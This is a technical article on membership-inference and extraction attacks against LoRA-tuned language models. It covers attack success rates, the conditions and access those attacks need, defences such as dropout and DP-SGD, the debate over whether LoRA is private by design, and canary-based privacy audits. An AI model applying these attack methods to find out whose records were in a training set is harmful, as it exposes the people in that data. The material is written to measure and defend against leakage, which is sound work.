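Ran and colleagues tested fifteen attacks, five of which were existing methods that they improved by adding the base model as a reference. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2 7B on news classification (AG News), chatbot conversations (OAsst) and medical exam questions (MedQA), using modest settings of rank 4 and three epochs. The training sets had 8,000 to 10,000 records. Each test used 512 records from the training set and 512 that were not in it.

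This table gives the AUC of the best attack in each case, first without and then with the base model.

| Model | News | Conversations | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.581 → 0.603 | 0.540 → 0.546 | 0.569 → 0.592 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.682 → 0.721 | 0.599 → 0.643 | 0.633 → 0.686 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.735 → 0.765 | 0.687 → 0.721 | 0.689 → 0.775 |

Min-K%++ was the most effective attack on Llama-2 for all three datasets. It focuses on the model's least likely tokens and compares each token's probability with those of the alternatives at the same position. Adding the base model to the attack raised its AUC by 0.086 on the medical questions and by about 0.03 on the other two datasets.

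Developers who use overfitting as a privacy check can miss leakage, as the Llama-2 result on conversations shows. The model's average loss was only 0.007 lower on its training data than on validation data. An attack based on loss alone had an AUC of 0.530, but the best attack reached 0.721. With more training, the best AUC rose further, approaching 1 after ten epochs, especially for Llama-2.

Ran and colleagues measured success only by AUC, so their results do not show how many people an attacker could identify with few false alarms. Their samples were also too small to measure this precisely, since a 1% false-positive rate allows only five errors among 512 non-members.

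### Full fine-tuning and LoRA on the same articles

Ilić and colleagues used 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, enough to measure low false-positive rates properly. Their attack, EZ-MIA, looks only at tokens where the fine-tuned model's first choice is wrong. For each of these it calculates how much fine-tuning changed the log-probability of the correct token:

δ = log p(tuned model) − log p(base model)

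The score is the sum of the increases divided by the sum of the decreases. If the changes are +0.6, +0.3 and −0.3, the score is 0.9/0.3 = 3. A high score suggests that the record was in the training set.

Looking at errors helps because training on a record leaves more of a trace where the model was doing badly. When a model gives the correct token a probability p, a training step raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p, so the increase is 19 times larger for a token at 5% than for one at 95%. In a LoRA-tuned Llama-2, the correct token moved up the model's ranking at 56% of error positions in members and 48% in non-members. Where the model was already right, the figures were 15% and 13%.

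Ilić and colleagues then compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on XSum, a collection of news articles. They trained for three epochs, using rank 16 for LoRA, and kept the version of each model with the lowest validation loss.

| Model | Method | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Full | 0.993 | 82.6% | 33.1% |
| GPT-2 | LoRA | 0.553 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
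| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | Full | 0.998 | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-2-XL | LoRA | 0.835 | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | Full | 0.999 | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Llama-2 | LoRA | 0.840 | 17.6% | 4.3% |

LoRA made training records much harder to detect in every model. With LoRA, the attack on GPT-2 was barely better than guessing. On Llama-2, it still found 17.6% of training records at a 1% false-positive rate, and at a 0.1% rate it found 43 times as many as guessing would.

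The comparison may exaggerate LoRA's advantage. Ilić and colleagues list the same learning rate for both methods, although LoRA usually needs a higher one, and they did not match the models by how well each had learned the articles.

### Why the gap narrows in larger models

At a 1% false-positive rate, full fine-tuning exposed 55 times as many members as LoRA in GPT-2, 13 times as many in GPT-2-XL and 6 times as many in Llama-2. The ratio fell partly because detection under full fine-tuning was already near 100% in GPT-2-XL. It could hardly rise further, so any increase in detection under LoRA had to reduce the ratio. The gap in detection rates was 81 percentage points for GPT-2, 91 for GPT-2-XL and 81 for Llama-2.

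LoRA's detection rate rose from 1.5% to 17.6%. Ilić and colleagues suggest that larger LoRA-tuned models memorize more. The adapters also grew, because an adapter of fixed rank has more parameters when the base model has wider matrices and more layers. A rank-16 adapter for Llama-2 7B has about 14 times as many parameters as one for the smallest GPT-2 when both are applied to comparable attention matrices.

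Experiments by Ran and colleagues help separate these explanations. When they varied the size of the base model but kept the number of trained parameters roughly constant, the risk rose with model size up to about 1 billion parameters and then fell. The larger adapter may therefore account for much of the rise between GPT-2-XL and Llama-2. This is only an inference, since the two teams used different attacks and datasets. GPT-2's result may also have been very low partly because the small model, with its small adapter and modest learning rate, learned little from the articles.

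Whatever the cause, the Llama-2 result is a better guide for tenants than the 55-fold reduction, because commercial adapters are usually made for models at least as large as the Llama-2 model tested.

### Less leakage than full fine-tuning, but more than none

LoRA can leak less than full fine-tuning and still leak enough for an attack to do better than guessing. How much it leaks within that range depends on its settings. The window-based attack provides the clearest evidence of this because it was tested at several LoRA ranks on the same data with Pythia-2.8B.

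| Training | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.578 | 1.8% | 3.93 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.634 | 2.9% | 3.88 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.698 | 4.8% | 3.82 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.748 | 7.4% | 3.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.837 | 14.6% | 3.49 |

Leakage and prediction quality both rise with rank, so some of LoRA's protection may come from the model learning less. No single rank is safe for every model. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an AUC of only 0.528 for an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA at rank 256, against 0.850 after full fine-tuning. The LoRA model again had worse perplexity.

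Two papers suggest that weaker learning does not fully explain why LoRA protects training data better than full fine-tuning. *SOFT* (2025) trained Pythia-6.9B with each method until performance was equal. LoRA still gave better protection, although attacks using a reference model continued to work. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that a LoRA-tuned Llama 3.2 3B reproduced less training text than a fully fine-tuned one at similar accuracy. This evidence is indirect because the experiment measured copying rather than membership.

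*LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) also reports lower membership scores for LoRA, with slightly worse predictions. The main counterexample is *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024), which describes LoRA and full fine-tuning as about equally resistant on Llama-2 7B. It used only one attack, the likelihood-ratio test from Carlini and colleagues, so a different attack might have shown a difference between them.

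A weak attack can also make LoRA look safe. On the LoRA-tuned Llama-2 from the XSum experiment, the simple loss attack had an AUC of 0.579 and found 1.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. On the same model, EZ-MIA had an AUC of 0.840 and found 17.6%.

The attack's success also depends on the data. With the same LoRA settings on Llama-2, EZ-MIA found 9.4% of members in Wikipedia text and 46.7% in AG News. In Enron emails, on another 8-billion-parameter model, it found only 3.3% despite an AUC of 0.886. Small training sets are more exposed. When Ilić and colleagues enlarged one from 10,000 to 250,000 records, the AUC for a LoRA-tuned Qwen model fell from 0.870 to 0.724. A tenant with a few thousand documents may therefore be more exposed than any of these tests suggest. All of these results are also averages over ordinary records, and the AUC can exceed 0.99 for a canary designed as a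 worst case.

### Dropout and the choice of layers

Ran and colleagues tried four defences on Llama-2: dropout, weight decay, differential privacy and leaving some matrices out of the adapter. Weight decay, which discourages large weights, made almost no difference. Differential privacy made the attacks little better than guessing, but it noticeably worsened the models and made training 7 to 31 times slower. Dropout and leaving out matrices reduced the risk with much smaller drawbacks.

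| Llama-2 adapter | News | Conversations | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, 5% dropout | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 |
| 95% dropout | 0.610 | 0.611 | 0.691 |
| 99% dropout | 0.553 | 0.543 | 0.602 |
| Up and gate matrices left out | 0.620 | 0.628 | 0.654 |

At 95% dropout, each training step switched off nearly all of the adapter's inputs, yet validation loss rose by less than 1% on every dataset. The increase was more noticeable at 99%. The standard rate of 5% had almost no effect on the attacks, so leaving dropout at a typical setting gives a tenant little protection.

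The up and gate matrices belong to the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token separately after attention has gathered information from the others. They expand the token's vector before a third matrix, called down, shrinks it. Adapting only the gate matrices gave an AUC of 0.706 on the news data, compared with 0.601 for all four attention matrices and 0.585 for the down matrices. Ran and colleagues adjusted the ranks to keep the number of trained parameters similar, so adapter size does not explain the difference. Savine's finding that value and output matrices matter most applied only to the choice among attention matrices.

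Leaving out the up and gate matrices had little effect on performance for news and conversations but a moderate effect for medical questions, which matters because medical tenants have some of the most sensitive records. Neither defence stopped the attacks completely. Ilić and colleagues used 5% dropout throughout, so it is unclear how well heavy dropout would work against EZ-MIA.

### What the attacker needs

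In the LoRA-Leak experiments, the attacker has the adapter's weights and can inspect anything the model computes. Another tenant of a hosted service normally has no such access. Some of the fifteen attacks require it because they calculate gradients or add noise to the weights. The more effective attacks, EZ-MIA and the window-based attack, need only the probability that the model assigns to each token of a text supplied by the attacker.

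Whether an outsider can get token probabilities depends on the service. vLLM has an option to return them for every token in a prompt. Ran and colleagues found that the hosted services of OpenAI and Hugging Face did not provide the loss on input text, which ruled out even the simple loss attack. Withholding probabilities makes an attack harder, but Lu and colleagues report that membership leakage persisted when their attacker saw only generated text. Their models learned by imitating a teacher model instead of through ordinary fine-tuning, and the attacker had similar data for training reference models, so the result may not apply to a typical adapter.

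How much an attacker can trust a flag depends on what share of the candidate records were in the training set. Most tests use equal numbers of members and non-members. With that mix, at the rates found for Llama-2 on XSum (17.6% of members and 1% of non-members flagged), about 95% of flagged records would be members. If only one candidate record in a hundred was in the training set, only about 15% of flagged records would be members. The greatest danger is from people who already have good reason to suspect that a record was used, such as a former employee or the other party to a contract.

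Publishing an adapter gives outsiders all the access that the attacks in LoRA-Leak require, and they can run all of those attacks for as long as copies exist. The owner of an adapter trained on confidential records should therefore treat publication as a possible disclosure of who or what was in the data, even if extraction tests found nothing.

For an adapter that outside customers can query, such as a support chatbot, the risk depends mainly on whether the service returns token probabilities. If it does, customers can run the strongest attacks without access to the weights. If it returns only text, there is little evidence about LoRA adapters, and the high detection rates above are not a fair estimate of the risk.

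A tenant who can query only the frozen base model and its own adapter cannot test another tenant's records this way. If an access failure lets an intruder query another tenant's adapter, the risk is the same as when an outside customer can query it, and the intruder also gets any probabilities the owner had enabled for internal use. If the intruder can copy the adapter file and the base model is public, the risk is the same as for a published adapter, and fixing the access check afterwards does not remove it.

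## What can be proved about adapters and differential privacy

A low score in an extraction or membership test shows only that one attack failed. Differential privacy (DP) limits every attack, including those nobody has invented yet, because it is a mathematical property of the training procedure. To get it, the trainer normally has to add random noise, which makes the adapter less accurate. Researchers disagree about whether LoRA's own randomness can replace the added noise, but the evidence strongly suggests it can't.

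### The definition in words

Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record, and run the same randomized training procedure on each. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every possible event E,

P(E | D) ≤ e^ε · P(E | D′) + δ

Here P(E | D) is the probability of E when the training data is D. E can be any outcome that depends on the trained adapter, such as "the adapter completes this patient's phone number correctly". One record can make any such outcome at most e^ε times as likely as it would otherwise be, plus a small extra probability δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 2,981 at ε = 8.

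The same formula caps the true-positive rate of a membership inference attack at any given false-positive rate. If E is the event that the attack flags a record that is in D but not in D′, then P(E | D) is the attack's true-positive rate and P(E | D′) is its false-positive rate. Ignoring δ, the caps at a 1% false-positive rate are as follows.

| ε | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% |
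| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 8 | Almost 100% |

A guarantee of ε = 8 does not rule out an attack that detects nearly every training record. Real attacks may detect far fewer, and *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) says it is unclear how much DP protects language models in practice.

The δ term allows for rare failures of the ε limit, and it has to be very small. Suppose a procedure published one record chosen at random from 10,000. It would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000, since each record has only that chance of being published, yet it would expose somebody every time. Trainers therefore usually set δ well below 1/n, where n is the number of individuals in the data, according to *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026).

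The same paper describes two properties that matter for adapters. Post-processing means that later computations cannot weaken the guarantee unless they use the private data again. If an adapter's weights are differentially private, so are all its answers and any merged copy of the model, and the owner can publish the weights. Composition means that privacy losses add up when several computations use the same data. In the simplest version, ten adapters, each trained on the same records at ε = 2, have a combined ε of 20, so a tenant who retrains every month on the same records weakens the guarantee each time.

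### Training an adapter with DP-SGD

The standard method is DP-SGD, a private version of stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. Ordinary training works out a gradient for each small batch of examples, which shows how to change the weights so that the model predicts those examples better. DP-SGD limits how much any one example can affect the gradient and then adds noise. Hu, Düngler and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA and Privacy*, set out a version for LoRA adapters (this is a different Hu from the one who introduced LoRA). It repeats these steps:

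1. Draw a random batch of b examples.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example, covering only the adapter's trainable weights.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length is greater than a limit C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise to every number in the sum, and divide by b. The amount of noise is proportional to C.
5. Use the result to update the adapter's weights.

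Clipping prevents any record, however unusual, from contributing more than C to the sum, and the noise is meant to hide a contribution of that size. A one-off contract or rare diagnosis therefore gets the same guarantee as a routine record.

Every training step reveals a little about the data, so the trainer also needs a privacy accountant, a calculation that turns the noise level and the number of steps into a total ε. With 10,000 records, batches of 100 and 10 epochs, training takes 1,000 steps, and adding up the ε of every step would give a uselessly high total. Methods such as the moments accountant and the Rényi accountant give a much lower total because they can take into account that each record is in only about 1% of the batches and that the worst case is very unlikely to occur at every step. Trainers usually choose a target ε first, then calculate how much noise they need to reach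 it.

Adapters suit DP-SGD because it adds noise to every weight, and adapters have fewer weights. With a clipping limit of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 1, the noise for a full 4096 by 4096 matrix has a total length of about 4,096, the square root of the number of weights. For a rank-16 adapter on that matrix, the length is about 362. In either case, the clipped gradients from a batch of 100 add up to a length of at most 100. The useful part of the gradient is still smaller than the adapter's noise, but over many steps it accumulates while the noise tends to cancel out. Larger batches also help because they add more gradients to the same amount of noise.

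*DP-SelFT* (Wu, 2026) describes DP fine-tuning as substantially less useful than ordinary fine-tuning, even with LoRA. Its method, which trains only selected parts of the model, narrows the gap on benchmark tasks.

### The argument that LoRA is already private

A LoRA adapter starts with random numbers in the matrix A and zeros in B. *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (Malekmohammadi and Farnadi, first posted in 2024 and revised in February 2026) argues that this randomness has the same effect as the noise in DP-SGD.

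Their argument is easiest to follow if A stays frozen and only B is trained, which is a variant of LoRA that some developers use. Let G be the gradient for the full weight matrix. Ordinary fine-tuning with a step size of η would change that matrix by −ηG. In LoRA, the gradient for B is GAᵀ, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. One step therefore changes the product BA by

−ηGAᵀA = −η[G + G(AᵀA − I)]

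where I is the identity matrix, which leaves G unchanged. The first term in the brackets is the ordinary gradient. The second is a random disturbance that averages zero if the numbers in A have a variance of 1/r. Its distribution gets close to Gaussian in wide matrices, and its variance falls as the rank r rises. A low-rank adapter thus behaves as if somebody had added noise to its gradients, with more noise at lower ranks.

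This alone would explain why LoRA often resists attacks, but Malekmohammadi and Farnadi also claim a formal DP guarantee for LoRA with a frozen A. Their proof assumes a limit C on the length of each example's gradient and a limit β on how quickly gradients change as the weights change. It also assumes that the total gradient has no direction in which it is zero or nearly zero. The guarantee applies only if this quantity is greater than 1:

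Γ = ηβbλ / (4C²T[(1 + ηβ)^T − 1])

Here b is the batch size, T is the number of training steps, and λ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the product of the total gradient and its transpose.

Realistic training runs cannot meet this condition. The smallest eigenvalue of a matrix is never larger than the average eigenvalue, which here is at most T²C²/n, where n is the number of rows in the weight matrix. The term in square brackets is at least Tηβ, so Γ can be at most b/(4n). The matrices that Malekmohammadi and Farnadi adapted in GPT-2 have 768 rows, so the guarantee needs batches of more than 3,072 examples, but their experiments used batches of 8 and 16. For a rank-16 adapter on GPT-2, their formula gives a useful guarantee, with ε near 1, only with batches of more than five million examples.

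### The proof that it is not

Hu, Düngler and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in January 2026. They proved that multiplying a gradient matrix by AᵀA, without adding noise, is not differentially private for any ε and any δ below 1. For some pairs of neighbouring datasets, some event has probability 1 under one dataset and 0 under the other, so an attacker who checks for that event learns which of the two the trainer used.

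Intuitively, neighbouring datasets almost never give the same output. If their gradients differ, multiplying both by the same AᵀA gives the same result only if every random row of A is exactly perpendicular to the difference. The chance of that is zero, just as a randomly thrown dart has no chance of landing on one exact point.

An attacker who doesn't know which A the trainer drew can still rule out some records, because AᵀA is symmetric. Suppose the gradient has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and multiplying by AᵀA turns them into (2, 1) and (1, 3). Symmetry means that the dot product of the first output row and the second gradient row must equal the dot product of the second output row and the first gradient row. Both are 1, so this gradient fits the output. If a different record would have made the first gradient row (1, 1), the dot products with the same output are 1 and 4, so the attacker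 can rule that record out.

When a gradient has only one row, there are no other rows to cross-check it against. Hu, Düngler and colleagues proved a DP guarantee for that case, provided that the gradients of neighbouring datasets point in nearly the same direction. LoRA's gradients are matrices with many rows, so this guarantee does not cover them.

The proof that LoRA with a frozen A is not always private also applies to ordinary LoRA. Because B starts at zero, the first training step leaves A unchanged and is identical in both variants. If ordinary LoRA were always private, an adapter released after one step would be private too, and the proof rules that out.

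The two claims cannot both hold for the same released weights. Malekmohammadi and Farnadi's February revision keeps the original claim and does not discuss the January result. The problem appears to be near the end of their proof, where they have shown that B is private when nobody else knows A and then treat multiplying B by A as harmless post-processing. Post-processing preserves privacy only if it doesn't reuse the randomness that hid the data, and here that randomness is A. Whether A is secret matters in practice because an adapter file contains both A and B.

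### A near-perfect attack and why others do worse

Hu, Düngler and colleagues also tested noise-free LoRA experimentally. They used a small image classifier and 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The extra record was an image of random noise, labelled with the class to which a similar model assigned the lowest probability. They trained 1,000 models with this record and 1,000 without it, froze A throughout, and compared the models' losses on the noise image.

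The AUC was at least 0.996 at every rank from 16 to 512, whether the model was trained from scratch or pretrained on other images. A low rank therefore gave this record almost no protection. The experiment did not use a language model, but the proof doesn't depend on the type of network.

These results are compatible with the much weaker results of attacks on LoRA language models. Ilić and colleagues, for example, had to recognize ordinary news articles, whereas the attacker in the CIFAR-10 experiment chose the most conspicuous record possible and knew all the other training data. DP must also hold against that attacker, because the definition covers every pair of neighbouring datasets. LoRA can make most records hard to detect without limiting how exposed the most vulnerable record is.

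The protection was also uneven in Malekmohammadi and Farnadi's own membership tests. They fine-tuned GPT-2 for 20 epochs on three text collections, with rank 16 for LoRA, and attacked it using a reference model trained on similar data. The table gives the AUC, with perplexity in brackets (lower is better).

| Training | Enron emails | PubMed articles | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.876 (18.5) | 0.929 (16.6) | 0.963 (27.7) |
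| LoRA | 0.757 (19.7) | 0.816 (18.8) | 0.961 (31.2) |
| LoRA with A frozen | 0.614 (21.9) | 0.546 (20.9) | 0.952 (37.9) |

On the PubMed articles, freezing A made the attack little better than guessing. On the Penn Treebank, a text collection often used in language research, the same settings gave almost no protection, and the attack still identified 56% of training records at a 1% false-positive rate. If a DP guarantee held for that run, its ε would have to be at least about 4. The model with A frozen also made the worst predictions on all three collections, so some of its resistance to the attack probably comes from learning less.

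### Low rank helps once there is noise

LoRA's randomness alone is not enough for DP, but Hu, Düngler and colleagues proved that it can strengthen the protection from added noise. In the version most relevant to small adapters, the trainer adds noise to the full gradient and then multiplies the result by a random low-rank matrix. An observer sees only the noisy gradient's projection onto a random r-dimensional subspace of the original d dimensions.

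When replacing one record shifts the gradient, on average only a fraction r/d of the shift's squared length falls within the slice. With r = 16 and d = 4096, this is 1/256 of the squared length, or 1/16 of the length. Because there is a smaller shift to mask, the same noise gives a smaller ε. Occasionally the slice lines up with the shift and reveals more than usual, and the proof adds the probability of this to δ. The benefit is greatest when the rank is much smaller than the width of the matrix.

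Membership tests on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. The two noise levels are in the researchers' own units.

| Noise level | AUC at rank 16 | AUC at rank 512 | Test accuracy at rank 16 | Test accuracy at rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 45% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 33% | 51% |

Without noise, the AUC had been above 0.99 at both ranks. The low-rank models were also less accurate, so these figures don't show that low rank gives better privacy at equal accuracy. A second experiment tested this by comparing the accuracy of methods at the same ε, training only the last layer of an image classifier. The low-rank method was more accurate than ordinary DP-SGD when ε was small. At larger ε, ordinary DP-SGD did as well or slightly better, because it needed less noise and had no restriction on rank.

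A developer cannot apply this result directly to a standard DP adapter. The method in the proof adds noise before the projection, while the usual method adds it afterwards. The experiment also drew a new random matrix at every step. Hu, Düngler and colleagues showed that the two methods add similar amounts of noise in a single step, but their version still did better in the tests, especially at low ranks. Nobody has yet shown how much the effect would help a language model.

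### Records, people and tenants

Every DP guarantee has a privacy unit, which is what may differ between the two neighbouring datasets. In the definition above, the unit was one record. But a phone number in an email signature may appear in a hundred emails, and replacing one email leaves the number in the other ninety-nine.

Basic group privacy extends a guarantee from one record to k records by multiplying ε by k. If training has ε = 8 per record, a fact spread over 100 records has ε = 800. The formula then allows the probability of any event to grow by a factor of e^800, which has 348 digits. That is enough to take the probability from practically zero to one, so the formula guarantees no meaningful protection for that fact.

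The guarantee actually becomes meaningless much sooner, because δ grows too. For k records, δ becomes k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ. Starting from ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, it is already 0.06 for two records. For three it is more than 1, so it sets no limit. To promise ε = 8 for 100 records by this method, the trainer would need ε = 0.08 per record and a far smaller δ, which would require much more noise. Better accounting may give a lower total for a particular training method, but the claim "ε = 8 per record" doesn't include that lower total.

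Such repetition is normal in company data. If a doctor's name occurs in hundreds of hospital summaries, as in the study by Szep and colleagues, record-level DP would limit what the adapter learned from any one summary but give the doctor very little protection. A patient with a single visit would be better protected than one with many records from a long illness.

For this reason, *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) argues that the privacy unit should be the user, so that everyone gets the same guarantee however many records they contributed. The paper evaluates two methods on text-generation tasks. One trains with a strict record-level guarantee and uses group privacy to extend it to the user level. The other changes DP-SGD to compute gradients on a fixed number of records from each user and limit what each user contributes. In both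 methods, the choice of which of a user's records to train on affects how useful the model is.

*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the prompt as its unit of privacy, and cites a 2025 study by Charles and colleagues of user-level training under a fixed computing budget. A user-level guarantee can fail to protect people who are mentioned in records that others wrote. If colleagues' emails contain Anna's phone number, replacing all of Anna's own emails doesn't remove it. A tenant that wants to protect everyone named in its files has to group the records by the people they mention, and one record may then belong to several groups.

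The unit can also be a whole tenant, so that neighbouring datasets differ in everything one customer supplied. This suits a component that many tenants trained together, such as the common basis or common centre in the memory-saving designs that Kliukovkin describes. Tenant-level DP is an approximate form of the non-interference that separate adapters provide. If ε and δ were zero, replacing all of tenant A's data would not change the distribution of tenant B's answers. As ε and δ increase, A's data can influence those answers more.

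Hiding a whole tenant takes a lot of noise relative to the training signal when there are few tenants. If 50 tenants train a shared component and each contributes an update of length at most 1 at each step, the sum of their updates has length at most 50. In the rank-16 example above, noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate has a length of about 362. With 100,000 tenants, the signal would be far stronger for the same noise.

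The same guarantee would defeat the purpose of a tenant's own adapter, because replacing that tenant's data would mean replacing the entire training set. A law firm's adapter would have to come out nearly the same whether the trainer used the firm's contracts or a hospital's notes, so it could learn almost nothing specific to the firm. The adapter's owner should instead ask for protection of records or people, which limits what the adapter's users can learn about any individual, and use access control to keep other tenants from using the adapter.

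A claim such as "trained with ε = 8" is incomplete without δ and the privacy unit. Readers also need to know whether neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a unit or by adding or removing one, since replacement can change the sum of clipped gradients by twice as much. They need to know what the guarantee covers (the final weights, every intermediate version, or only the answers) and whether the stated ε and δ account for earlier training runs on the same data. If the proof depends on assumptions about the data or the gradients, as Malekmohammadi and Farnadi's does, the claim gives little assurance unless somebody has checked those assumptions.

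### A guarantee for answers only

Segal and colleagues proposed a different kind of protection in February 2026, aimed specifically at extraction. The trainer splits the data into two halves and fine-tunes a separate model on each. A memorized record should then influence only one of the models, so the system keeps the preferences that both share and suppresses those that only one has. The method is not differential privacy and adds no noise to training.

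To choose each token of an answer, the system runs both fine-tuned models and the base model. For each fine-tuned model, it keeps the scores of the ten tokens that contribute most to the difference from the base model. The smoothing step resets the other tokens, about 32,000, to the base model's scores. The system then takes the lower of the two models' scores for every token and converts the results back into probabilities.

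Each token's score is its relative probability, which is its probability divided by the geometric mean of all the tokens' probabilities. In a small example from the paper, one model has memorized that the next digit is 0 and gives it a probability of 91%, with 1% for each other digit. The other model was not trained on the record and gives every digit 10%. Taking the lower of the two raw probabilities for each digit and rescaling still gives 0 a probability of 53%. Using relative probabilities instead reduces this to 15%, close to the second model's 10%.

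The guarantee limits how much an attacker can learn from each token by comparing the protected system with a similar one trained without the targeted records. For a token that smoothing has reset to the base model's preference, the protected system's probability is at most about 1.05 times the other system's, multiplied by a correction for the overall shape of the two distributions. Segal and colleagues expect this correction to be small for most prompts, but the proof doesn't show that. The limits are weaker for tokens that smoothing leaves alone, and they multiply over the length of a secret.

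The guarantee holds only if at least one of the two models was trained without the sensitive record or anything equivalent to it, so it doesn't cover a phone number that appears in both halves of the data. Segal and colleagues suggest putting similar records in the same half, and cite earlier work in which related methods kept a comparable level of protection when as much as a third of the data overlapped. Exact copies are easy to group, but a fact that appears in many different documents is much harder to keep in one half, so this defence has the same difficulty with repetition as record-level DP. The limits also rest on a comparison of probabilities that is the best possible membership test only under certain assumptions, so a stronger kind of attack may exist.

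In tests with LoRA, the defence reduced the average number of ID digits recovered from 9.79 to 0.39. It protected ordinary text less. Given the start of a passage from a training set of mathematical abstracts, an attacker predicted the next token correctly 84% of the time without the defence and 46% with it. The rate for passages the model had never seen was 38%. The fully fine-tuned models in this test had trained for 50 epochs to encourage memorization.

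The protected system needs three model runs per token instead of one. Segal and colleagues expect only a modest delay because the runs can happen in parallel on a single GPU, but that doesn't reduce the total computation. Training takes about as much computation as before, since each model sees half the data. Smoothing itself hardly affected quality. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, went from 45.83% to 45.75%. In the main tests, the protected system predicted new text at least as well as a single model trained on one of the halves. The paper doesn't report the comparison a tenant would want, with a single model trained on all the data, which would show how much splitting the data reduces quality.

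For a shared service, the biggest limitation is that the guarantee covers only the combined answers. An intruder who copies the two sets of fine-tuned weights can avoid the defence by querying each one directly. An adapter trained with DP-SGD, however, keeps its guarantee even if someone steals the file.

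## Audits that plant secrets in the training data

In a privacy audit, the tester adds invented records, called canaries, to the training data and then attacks the model to see whether it retained them. A differential privacy (DP) guarantee sets an upper limit on how much any attack can reveal, and the audit gives a lower limit by showing how much one attack did reveal. If the lower limit exceeds the upper limit, the DP claim is wrong.

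Canaries have some advantages over real records. The auditor knows exactly which ones the model trained on, and a newly invented string cannot have been in the base model's pretraining data, as the emails in the Enron experiments may have been. A leaked canary harms nobody, so auditors can read the canaries, repeat them as often as they like and publish the results.

### Exposure

The method goes back to *The Secret Sharer* (2019), in which Carlini, Liu and colleagues planted sequences in training data to measure unintended memorization. Their score, exposure, depends on how highly the trained model ranks the planted secret among the alternatives that the auditor could have planted instead:

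exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

Suppose the secret is one of 1,024 possible codes. The auditor ranks the codes by the probability the model assigns to each. If the planted code ranks first, its exposure is 10 − 0 = 10 bits, and an attacker who tried the codes in order would succeed on the first guess. At rank 512 the exposure is 10 − 9 = 1 bit, and at rank 1,024 it is 10 − 10 = 0 bits.

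If a model retained nothing, every rank is equally likely, so half of all canaries score at least 1 bit, a quarter at least 2 and an eighth at least 3. The average score is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits, rather than zero. A score of 3 bits for a single canary is therefore weak evidence, and auditors need to average over many canaries.

The most detailed results for LoRA come from Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Pythia 1B, a model whose pretraining data is public, and began 1% of the training records with a ten-token canary. They compared each canary with 256 fresh ones of the same type, so the highest possible exposure was 8 bits. The table gives average results for random-token canaries when the model was fine-tuned without DP. "Near" data resembles Pythia's pretraining text, and "far"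 data does not.

| Method | Exposure on far data | Exposure on near data |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 2.59 | 3.03 |
| Output layer only | 3.16 | 2.26 |
| Full fine-tuning | 6.33 | 5.98 |
| Prefix tuning | 6.71 | 7.41 |

Prefix tuning trains a set of vectors that the model processes as if they came before the prompt, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. On near data, a typical canary ranked about 31st out of 256 under LoRA, about fourth under full fine-tuning, and first or second under prefix tuning. Marek and colleagues also tried canaries made of rare tokens, common tokens and invisible characters such as zero-width spaces. Under LoRA, the averages for the four canary types ranged from 2.0 to 3.3 bits.

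These scores partly reflect the probabilities the base model already assigned. With DP at ε = 8, the random canaries in Enron emails had an exposure of about 0.7 under LoRA, full fine-tuning and output-layer tuning. Three methods are unlikely to produce such similar scores, all well below 1.44, unless the ranking came mostly from the base model they share. On one set of book extracts, LoRA's exposure was 3.65 without DP and 2.05 with strong DP. Fine-tuning therefore probably added about 1.6 bits, less than the 2.2 bits obtained by subtracting 1.44. Measuring exposure before and after fine-tuning would remove this uncertainty.

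### From detected canaries to a lower bound on epsilon

To test a DP claim, the auditor plants some canaries, holds back others of the same kind, and runs a membership test on both groups. The DP definition requires that

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

where TPR is the share of planted canaries that the test flags and FPR is the share of held-back canaries that it flags by mistake. Rearranging gives a lower bound:

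ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If the test flags 20% of planted canaries and 1% of the others, and δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3. A provider that claimed ε = 1 for this training run would have made a mistake, perhaps in the code that adds the noise or in calculating the total privacy loss.

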